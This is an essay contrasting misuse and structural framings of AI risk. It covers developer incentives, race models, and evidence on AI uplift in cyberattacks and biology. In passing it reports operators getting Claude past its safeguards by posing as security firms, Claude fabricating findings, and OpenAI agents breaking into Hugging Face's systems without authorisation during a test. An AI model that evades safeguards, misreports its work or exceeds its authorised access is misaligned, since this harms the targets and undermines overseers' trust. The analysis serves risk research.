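# Misuse and structural framings of AI risk, and the attention each gives to developer incentives

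## What misuse, accident and structure mean as descriptions of AI risk

Artificial intelligence can cause harm in several ways. A fraudster can use it to imitate a voice on the telephone, a self-driving car can misread the road, or a company can cut its testing short because a competitor is about to launch. People who write about AI risk tend to discuss different remedies depending on which of these they start with.

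Writers who use a misuse framing of AI risk focus on malicious users and how to stop them. Those who use a structural framing focus on the incentives, competition and institutions that shape what developers, users and states do. Much of the debate between them concerns what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, stand to gain or lose when they train, release and price a model. Some critics hold that talk of criminals and terrorists draws attention away from those gains and losses. Readers need to know what the terms mean to check that claim, and "structural" has caused particular confusion.

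### Misuse and accident

The older scheme divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out a research programme on accidents alone, which they attributed to poor design. A system might pursue the wrong objective, or one that people cannot practically check often, or it might do something harmful while still learning.

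Definitions of misuse differ. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, counted unethical use in general, with malicious use as the clearest case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind, added the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. Under that condition, a developer cannot misuse its own model, so if a company knowingly releases something dangerous for profit, the harm has to be classified as something other than misuse.

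### What structure adds

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both then at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wanted to keep the two older categories, misuse and accident, and add to them. They argued that an analyst who uses only those categories tends to look at the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong, even though the chain is often much longer. Policymakers then choose measures that act on that last step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the culpable.

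Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so the mechanism fits neither the accident nor the misuse category. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

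They use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives in which people act, as opposed to any one person's agency. The contrast is clearest in the counterfactuals. An analyst of misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or access, and an analyst of accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. In both cases, changing one agent makes the harm much less likely. A structural analyst starts from situations in which such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

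Structures influence AI, and AI can also change structures. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI lets a rival track missiles and submarines much more closely, even a defensively minded state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and this could lead to a war in which no AI system took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration, and its plausibility remains open. They also mention markets moving towards monopoly because AI gives large firms an advantage.

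Structures also change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same career and market pressures.

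The dispute over developer incentives is about this influence of structure on AI, but official lists of "structural" or "systemic" risks often focus on AI's influence on society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines systemic risks as risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Shah and colleagues name incentives and culture as the drivers of structural risk, but give examples such as AI companions that distract people from real relationships, or a gradual loss of human control over political decisions. When a policy document refers to "structural risk", the term may therefore not cover a company's reasons for releasing a model early.

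Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, gave each direction its own category and added a third for feedback loops, in which technology and competition drive each other. His historical example is unrestricted submarine warfare, which all parties to the First World War had considered unthinkable until one of them began it and the others followed. The AI counterpart is race dynamics, the pressure to move faster or take more risk because rivals may get ahead. Kilian concedes that it is hard to determine whether the structure or the technology came first.

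### Two corrections

After 2019 people began to use "structural risk" for rather different ideas. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clarify the term. They held that structure is first of all a perspective that an analyst can apply to any risk, including an ordinary accident or a plain case of misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. An analyst can instead ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

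Several of their examples deliberately overlap with the older categories. Suppose researchers publish a language model to build their reputations, and someone else uses it to mass-produce misinformation. Malice and incentives both contributed to the harm. Clarke later found even this treatment too elaborate, and wrote in a comment under the post that the main point was simply that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. Clarke thought that sorting risks by which of these "mostly" applies was unclear and probably unnecessary.

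Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that neither term fits the behaviour he expects from AI developers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably final.) He expects them to deploy AI recklessly and without accounting for externalities, the harms their decisions impose on other people. "Misuse" is the wrong word because such developers don't want a disaster. "Accident" is also wrong, at least if it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because the developers knew of the danger or should have known. Krueger suggests that they act out of ordinary selfishness, and that most people will accept some added risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

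Lawyers already have terms for three cases between intent and pure accident: oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knows harm is possible; and negligence, where the person should have known.

Many of the replies under Krueger's post disputed the word "accident" more than the danger itself. John Wentworth wrote that the word makes him think of industrial accidents, in which nobody mitigated a painfully obvious risk. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted a short way to distinguish a catastrophe that an AI system's makers wanted from one they did not, because newcomers often assume that the discussion is about villains. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to excuse everyone from blame.

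Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and his argument on that point is stronger than Byrnes's. Byrnes agreed that a war in which both sides' AI systems did as their generals wished, and together killed everyone, would be neither an accident nor misuse. Calling a result an "accident" does little harm if it means only that nobody wanted the result, but it can mislead readers into assuming that nobody expected it.

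### A classification, a causal claim and a framing

People use the word "structural" when they list risks, make claims about causes or decide what to study. Each use needs a different kind of argument, and people easily shift from one to another.

A classification of risks should be judged by whether it helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but warns that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of mitigation that works on them, and refuse to call the result a categorisation. Their plan leaves out structural risks, which they consider much harder for a developer to address.

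*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes their causes as, respectively, intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. The categories describe different kinds of things. "Malicious use" refers to what a user wants and "AI race" to a pressure on nations and companies, so one event can easily involve both. The paper puts the theft of a model by criminals under organizational risks. Its remedies for malicious use include legal liability for developers, so a company may have to pay for harm it caused or failed to prevent, even when an analyst attributes that harm to the user's bad intent.

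*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two questions more fully. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and systemic risks, and treats race dynamics separately, as an amplifier that makes all three more likely and more severe.

That last part is a causal claim, so it could be false. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes a more ambitious causal claim, that the organisations that build AI may be structurally predisposed to drift towards failure without negligence or malice, and that the drift can continue while staff complete every safety process. It bases this on a pattern common to three earlier technological disasters. Those cases can illustrate a mechanism, but they cannot show how many organisations with the same pattern never had a disaster, which matters for any prediction about AI companies. Krueger goes further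 and holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He offers no measurement, and if Clarke and Whittlestone are right that structure is a perspective, there is no such proportion to measure.

A framing is a choice about what to pay attention to, so it is neither true nor false, though a poor choice can waste a great deal of effort. Someone may believe that competition between companies causes much of the misuse of AI and still spend a career catching criminals, because that is the part they can do something about. Classifying a harm as misuse therefore does not show that the user was its main cause, though people often infer this. They also often infer that a regulator should start with incentives if these contributed to the harm, which does not follow, because incentives may be the hardest cause to change.

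### One crime under both framings

Suppose a criminal pays for a month's access to a frontier model, gets it to write malware, and uses the malware to lock a hospital's records for ransom.

Under a misuse framing, investigators ask who the attacker is and how to stop him. They consider police work, closing accounts, and safeguards, which are measures a developer adds to prevent harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring and access limits. They also need to know the uplift, meaning how much more harm he could do with the model than with the tools already available. If he could have bought equally good malware elsewhere at the same price, the model made little difference, and restricting it will not achieve much.

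Under a structural framing, investigators ask why access was so cheap, why the safeguards were weak, and why the hospital was running software with a known vulnerability. They look at what each party had to gain or lose. An identity check might have turned away paying customers. Another month of testing might have let a rival launch first. The hospital may have had no money for maintenance. The harm to patients whose treatment stops is an externality, because the subscription price didn't account for it. Liability would make the developer, or whoever else a court found responsible, pay for some of that harm.

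The two accounts are consistent on the facts but differ in what the investigators hold fixed. Under a misuse framing, investigators take the market as given and try to change the criminal's prospects, while under a structural framing they take the supply of criminals as given and try to change the market.

### The replacement test

One way to judge how far structure accounts for a harm is to ask whether a different person in the same position would have done the same. If so, the cause lies in the structure. This test follows from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about risks that stay level when one agent changes, and similar ideas appear in medicine. Reason (2000), a psychologist writing in the *BMJ*, criticised the "person approach" to error and argued that a safe culture needs a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. A guide for patient safety incidents from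 EPUT, a National Health Service trust in England, includes a similar "substitution test", in which investigators ask whether peers with comparable experience and qualifications would behave the same way in similar circumstances. If they would, action that singles out the individual is unlikely to be appropriate.

In the malware case, the answer depends on which person we replace and with whom. If an ordinary customer had been in the criminal's place, there would almost certainly have been no attack, so the criminal's intent explains why this subscription led to a crime. But if another extortionist had been there, the hospital would still have lost its records. An analyst has to decide how much of a person's character counts as part of the "position", and a careless choice will produce whichever result the analyst wanted.

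The same test applies to the developer, and can count for or against it. If any rival would have set the same price and run the same checks, the market explains what happened. But if rivals under the same pressure did verify their customers, the explanation is the company's own choice not to.

Hendrycks and colleagues' discussion of malicious use includes an extreme case of misuse and an extreme case of structural risk. In the first, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hardly any other group with the same means would have done it, so the cause lies with the cult. In the second, they imagine many research groups that could each publish an AI system with biological research capabilities. The least cautious group determines the outcome for everyone, so persuading one of the others not to publish changes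 nothing.

The test is harder to apply to real companies. A hospital investigator can compare a nurse with thousands of other nurses. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each considers the others when setting its prices and release dates, so what one developer did is poor evidence of what it would have done in a rival's position.

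## The case for putting malicious users first

The Aum Shinrikyo cult hoped for the end of the world, and its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Writers who put malicious users first worry about what a similar group could do if expert help were almost free. Their argument has four premises, for which the evidence is uneven: someone trying to do harm is more dangerous than bad luck, cheap AI capabilities let a few people harm many, the harm could come soon, and developers can measure the danger and block it at known points.

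### The four premises

Accidental failures result from chance and bad design, and most are minor. Someone who wants to cause damage looks for the rare serious failure, and tries again when a safeguard blocks the attempt. A filter that blocks 99 attempts in 100 would work well against random errors, but poorly against a person who can make a thousand attempts.

Shah and colleagues reason similarly in their safety plan for Google DeepMind. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from honest mistakes extremely unlikely, and that defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop a mistake. They allow for two exceptions. An AI system doing research might develop a harmful technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might deploy unreliable systems because their rivals are doing so. The second exception is a structural risk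 because it arises from competitive pressure.

According to Shah and colleagues, societies have so far prevented small groups from deliberately causing mass harm by making it difficult, through police and intelligence work, and unappealing, through the threat of prison. AI could weaken both barriers by giving one user the expertise of a weapons specialist and the labour of a large staff, so that he depends less on accomplices, and by helping him avoid detection. One person can already use a car as a weapon, and may later be able to use a fleet of them. Shah and colleagues add that AI could also help the police, and they leave open which side gains more.

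Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a 2021 case in which two researchers adapted a drug-discovery model to look for poisons instead of medicines. Within hours, the model had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules on an ordinary laptop, some with a higher predicted lethality than known chemical weapons. Using one to cause harm would still require the ingredients, equipment and skill to make and spread it. Easier access to knowledge is therefore most dangerous where lack of knowledge was the main obstacle.

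The harm could also come soon, because an attacker can use a model as soon as he gets access to it. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as building up slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to respond. This contrast fits some of their examples, such as a gradual loss of human control over politics, better than others. A developer that skips a month of testing to beat a rival can cause harm just as quickly as a criminal.

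To measure a dangerous capability, testers can give a model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and count how many it completes. Developers set a threshold in advance, at the level where the model would significantly increase an attacker's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. If the model scores below the threshold, its developer can argue that it is incapable of the harm. Otherwise, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, usually by paying people to attack them. Shah and colleagues recommend giving these testers unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than they do.

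The points where a developer can block misuse are also fairly well known. It can protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users do, and restrict dangerous functions to people it has vetted. Competitive pressure is much harder to test or eliminate.

### Why Google DeepMind left structural risks out

Shah and colleagues' plan has four risk areas, each with its own main driver.

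| Area | Key driver | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Aims to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities |
| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | Aims to improve oversight in training, and to limit the damage if training fails |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | Leaves them to standard safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and the like | Leaves them to future work and to other institutions |

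Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that structural risks don't go away when one person behaves differently. Shah and colleagues add that these risks often need bespoke approaches, and that many require new norms or institutions. People also disagree about what would count as a solution, which is partly a political question. An AI company's engineers can train a model to refuse a request, but they have few ways to change the market the company sells it in.

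This is a reasonable way for a company to divide up the work, but it doesn't show that structural risks are smaller. Shah and colleagues call them a much bigger category than the others, and technical work only half of the picture. They also warn that competition could set off a race to the bottom on safety unless developers and governments agree on standards. The plan therefore relies on others to deal with the incentives. A government that copied the plan's priorities would be adopting limits that suit a company, even though governments, unlike companies, can pass laws.

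The plan also gives misalignment as much weight as misuse. It supports starting with adversaries, and one of the two adversaries it covers is the AI system itself.

### What it costs to stop misuse

Almost every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. When someone asks how to break into a network, the developer often can't tell whether that person is a criminal or the one whose job is to protect it.

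Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which a person acquires the capability, the misuse reaches its victims, and society responds. They generally prefer to act late in the chain, when more of the facts are known, as most criminal law does. They would restrict the capability itself where later measures are inadequate, the harm is large, and the restriction can be targeted well.

Poisons are a good candidate for restrictions on what AI models can do, since the harm is severe and defending every possible target is impractical. Such restrictions are less suited to fraudulent emails, which look much like marketing, so Anderljung and Hazell would rather have developers log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them.

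To judge a particular restriction, they multiply two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses it catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it catches) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Their verbal definition of targetedness inverts the ratio, but the formula fits the rest of their argument, in which a higher value is better. If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefits it blocks.

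As a hypothetical example, suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is 0.1, so the model is very beneficial overall. A filter stops 90% of malicious requests and wrongly stops 3% of legitimate ones, which gives a targetedness ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 3, so the filter is worth having, even though it turns away about 330 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops.

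But suppose that four out of five of the malicious users the filter stops get equally good help elsewhere. The filter then prevents only a fifth as much harm, the product falls to 0.6, and the filter does more harm than good. Much of the argument therefore depends on uplift.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important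 steps. The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it identified them.

This is good evidence that adversaries look for ways around safeguards and that a developer can sometimes catch them, but it is weaker evidence of uplift. The group already had plenty of resources and relied mostly on standard, publicly available tools. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many intrusions would have succeeded without Claude, and it could see only its own model's part in the campaign. Its conclusion that less experienced groups could now mount similar attacks was still a prediction.

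Anthropic has since reported cases closer to that prediction. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams to biological misuse. The security news site CyberScoop reported that one was a workshop for software exploits run by Chinese undergraduates, and that Anthropic concluded AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The news outlet WDBO quoted Anthropic's caution that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it had found, so they can show what some users manage to do but not how common it is.

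Anthropic reached a similar view from a larger sample, 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The dangerous users stood out for how well they orchestrated the work, and no longer for their technical skill. Any sample of banned accounts leaves out the people Anthropic failed to catch.

Controlled tests avoid that problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

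The following month, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete reliably, measured in hours of expert human work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether their results reflect a new trend or a single jump, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or longer.

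The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that it is uncertain whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A hospital running software with a known vulnerability may still be at risk.

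OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on somewhat harder targets. The company rates models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

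In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber capability, the level below Critical. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

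OpenAI wrote the threshold and ran most of these tests itself, and a developer may benefit if people believe its model is formidable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating its model's capabilities, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But AISI's results didn't come from Anthropic, and the Critical rating also hurt OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The capabilities look real, but their effect on the number of successful attacks is still largely unmeasured.

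The Critical rating also covers more than misuse. OpenAI says severe harm could come from a malicious person using the model, or from the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second had already happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cyber evaluation that involved no malicious user.

### How well blocking works

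OpenAI's figures for Astra also give some idea of how effective safeguards can be. In its tests with jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker needs only some requests to succeed, so OpenAI adds filters and monitoring to catch what the model lets through. It expects these measures to interrupt some legitimate security work, and at first only a small group of testers can use the most advanced cyber functions.

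A dangerous skill is harder for a developer to remove when it is tied to useful ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers the ability to attack networks to be increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A model that is good at finding flaws to repair them will probably also be good at finding them for an attacker. This leaves developers with controls on access, which Anderljung and Hazell expect to restrict legitimate users too.

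Access controls also lose their value when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and users can often remove its safeguards with some further training. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests. The gap was smaller in its later tests, although AISI cautions that open-weight models may not catch up as fast with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On those figures, restricting a dangerous capability delays attackers by some months. The delay can be very valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, but it is temporary.

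### Evidence from biology

The argument about small groups matters most for biological weapons, since an infectious agent can spread far beyond its first victims. But the best experiment so far on these weapons found no clear uplift from AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

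Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised a success rate of 6.6% to roughly 12%.

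Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers turned to this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which they had specified in advance.

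The trial also counts against part of the premise about measurement, because it suggests that testing a model by itself can give a misleading idea of what a person can do with it. Frontier models beat experts on many written tests of biology, but both groups of novices rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and a novice may not notice such errors.

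It is unclear how far the result applies to a real attacker. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had four hours of training in how to use them. Someone with more skill or better tools might have gained more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. But they also supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, which is help a real attacker would not have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

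### Acting before there is proof

A sceptic can therefore object that uplift over existing tools is often unproven. The biology trial found no significant effect. In cybersecurity, there is strong evidence of what the models can do but little evidence of how many attacks would have failed without them. Restrictions are certain to have drawbacks, and their benefits may turn out to be small.

Those who put malicious users first reply that proof may come too late. Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind them, because they can't wait to observe the harm first.

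Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and a model raises its yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model then adds 100 expected deaths a year. No trial with 153 novices could detect such a change, and decades might pass without an attack, so the lack of proof would be only weak evidence that the danger wasn't real.

This reply is sound, but on its own it could justify almost any restriction, since anyone can imagine a large enough disaster. Shah and colleagues limit it by also holding that giving up AI's major benefits requires significant evidence. The two positions are compatible if the evidence a developer needs depends on how burdensome the measure is. Running tests and agreeing on thresholds impose relatively little burden, so a plausible danger is reason enough to do them, but withholding a useful model for years would require much more evidence.

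OpenAI's handling of Astra fits this pattern. In August 2026 it paused internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements, when it could say only that a Critical rating was possible. It confirmed the rating 25 days later. If the later tests had ruled out that rating, the company would have lost a few weeks.

However, the argument from precaution doesn't justify putting misuse ahead of other dangers. Reckless competition between developers could also end in catastrophe, and waiting for proof would be just as harmful there. The case for putting malicious users first has to rest on developers' ability to test for the danger and restrict access, and that depends on their willingness to do both when it loses them customers or slows them down.

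## The case for putting competition between developers first

Safety measures can cause delays and lose customers, and a developer's willingness to accept this depends partly on whether its rivals accept it too. People who put competition first start from this point and argue that even well-meaning developers can produce a dangerous outcome, because each gains from speed while other people bear much of the risk.

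The argument combines externalities with race dynamics, which can occur separately. If a developer never had to pay for harm to strangers, it would have little financial reason to prevent that harm, even with no rivals. A developer that would be bankrupted by its own failure may still cut corners when a rival is close behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit, separately from race dynamics.

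### Who gains from speed and who bears the risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the problem as a market failure, in which companies' incentives don't lead to the level of safety that would be best for society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. One example is AI-generated sexual imagery of people who didn't consent, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victim.

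Competition discourages caution, since a cautious company may lose market share to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as strategically important may face a similar choice between safety rules and keeping up with other countries. Liability could shift some of the costs of harm back to the developer, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law can do this. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the companies that build on its model, and the users share responsibility.

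Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, so it is a fair guide to what specialists find plausible. But it mostly reviews arguments about what competition "may" do and doesn't measure the effect. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. This counts against the crude argument that competition drives safety spending down to nothing, although there is little evidence on how well such measures work in the long term.

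Competitive pressure is probably strongest on companies that could fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of frontier AI startups worry about survival as well as market dominance, despite their companies' high valuations. A company that expects to fail if it comes second has little to lose from a risky release.

### A game with two developers

An invented example shows how two sensible developers can end up in a race that hurts both. They compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each wins half the time. A fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time, but a fast winner's system fails disastrously 20% of the time, and then the prize is lost.

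If both developers are careful, each expects 50. A fast developer facing a careful one wins 80% of the time and avoids disaster in 80% of those wins, so it expects 64, while its careful rival expects 20. If both are fast, each wins half the time and avoids disaster in 80% of those wins, so each expects 40.

| A developer's choice | Expects, if its rival is careful | Expects, if its rival is fast |
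|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 20 |
| Fast | 64 | 40 |

Each developer does better by choosing speed, whether its rival is fast or careful. Both therefore choose speed and expect 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though neither developer wants a disaster or has misunderstood the situation.

The risk of disaster is zero if both developers are careful, 16% if one is fast, and 20% if both are fast. Once one developer is fast, the other can reduce the risk by only four percentage points by being careful, and would give up half its expected winnings. This roughly fits Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risks.

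*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes these payoffs. It argues that racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) carries larger risks and smaller gains than advocates of racing believe, so a developer that races acts against its own interests. In the two-developer game, this would mean a higher chance that a fast winner fails. If that chance is above 37.5%, a developer no longer gains by being fast against a careful rival, and if it is above 60%, a developer doesn't gain by being fast against a fast rival either.

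But developers have to agree on how high the risk is, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Suppose one developer puts the risk of failure at 30% and the other at 50%. The more worried developer would be careful if its rival were, since speed would bring it an expected payoff of only 40. But the more optimistic one will be fast in any case. Against a fast rival, the worried developer expects a payoff of 25 from speed and 20 from care, so it joins a race that it considers a mistake.

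### Making the developer pay for failure

Now suppose a developer pays a penalty D whenever its system fails. A fast developer facing a careful one fails 16% of the time, so it expects 64 − 0.16D. Being careful instead would bring it 50, which is better once D exceeds 87.5. If both are fast, each fails 10% of the time and expects 40 − 0.1D. Being careful against a fast rival brings only 20, so it is better only once D exceeds 200.

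When D is between 87.5 and 200, each developer does best by copying the other. If D is 150, two careful developers expect 50 each, and one that sped up would expect only 40. Two fast developers expect 25 each, and one that slowed down would expect only 20. Whether they end up careful or fast therefore depends on what each thinks the other will do. A credible promise could be enough to move them from fast to careful, which is one reason some people want developers to agree on a common pace.

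A penalty that would deter one developer from racing against a careful rival can therefore be less than half the penalty needed to stop a race that has already begun. Either penalty also works only if a court finds the developer responsible and the developer can pay.

### What the game leaves out

The table's most serious omission is harm to outsiders. Suppose a disaster costs everyone else 1,000. When both developers are fast, outsiders expect to lose 200, while the developers together expect to win 80. If the developer had to pay for all the harm from a disaster, D would be 1,000 and both developers would be careful.

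The game also leaves out any gains to outsiders from speed, such as getting a useful medicine sooner. It assumes that careful developers never fail and that both developers are equally skilled. It has only one round, so neither developer can build a reputation or punish the other later.

The result also depends heavily on how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 55% of the time, it would expect 44 against a careful rival, less than the 50 it would expect by being careful. Against a fast rival, it would expect 45 by being careful and 40 by being fast. Both developers would therefore choose care even without a penalty. The game shows that a harmful race is possible among well-meaning developers, but researchers would have to measure the trade-off in real companies to know how often they face one.

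### Published models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a more general model. Each of n teams chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each also has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than precautions do. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

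A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company that cares only about its own profit, e = 1 even if it bears the rival no ill will, because the rival's success is worth nothing to it.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a loss. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1:

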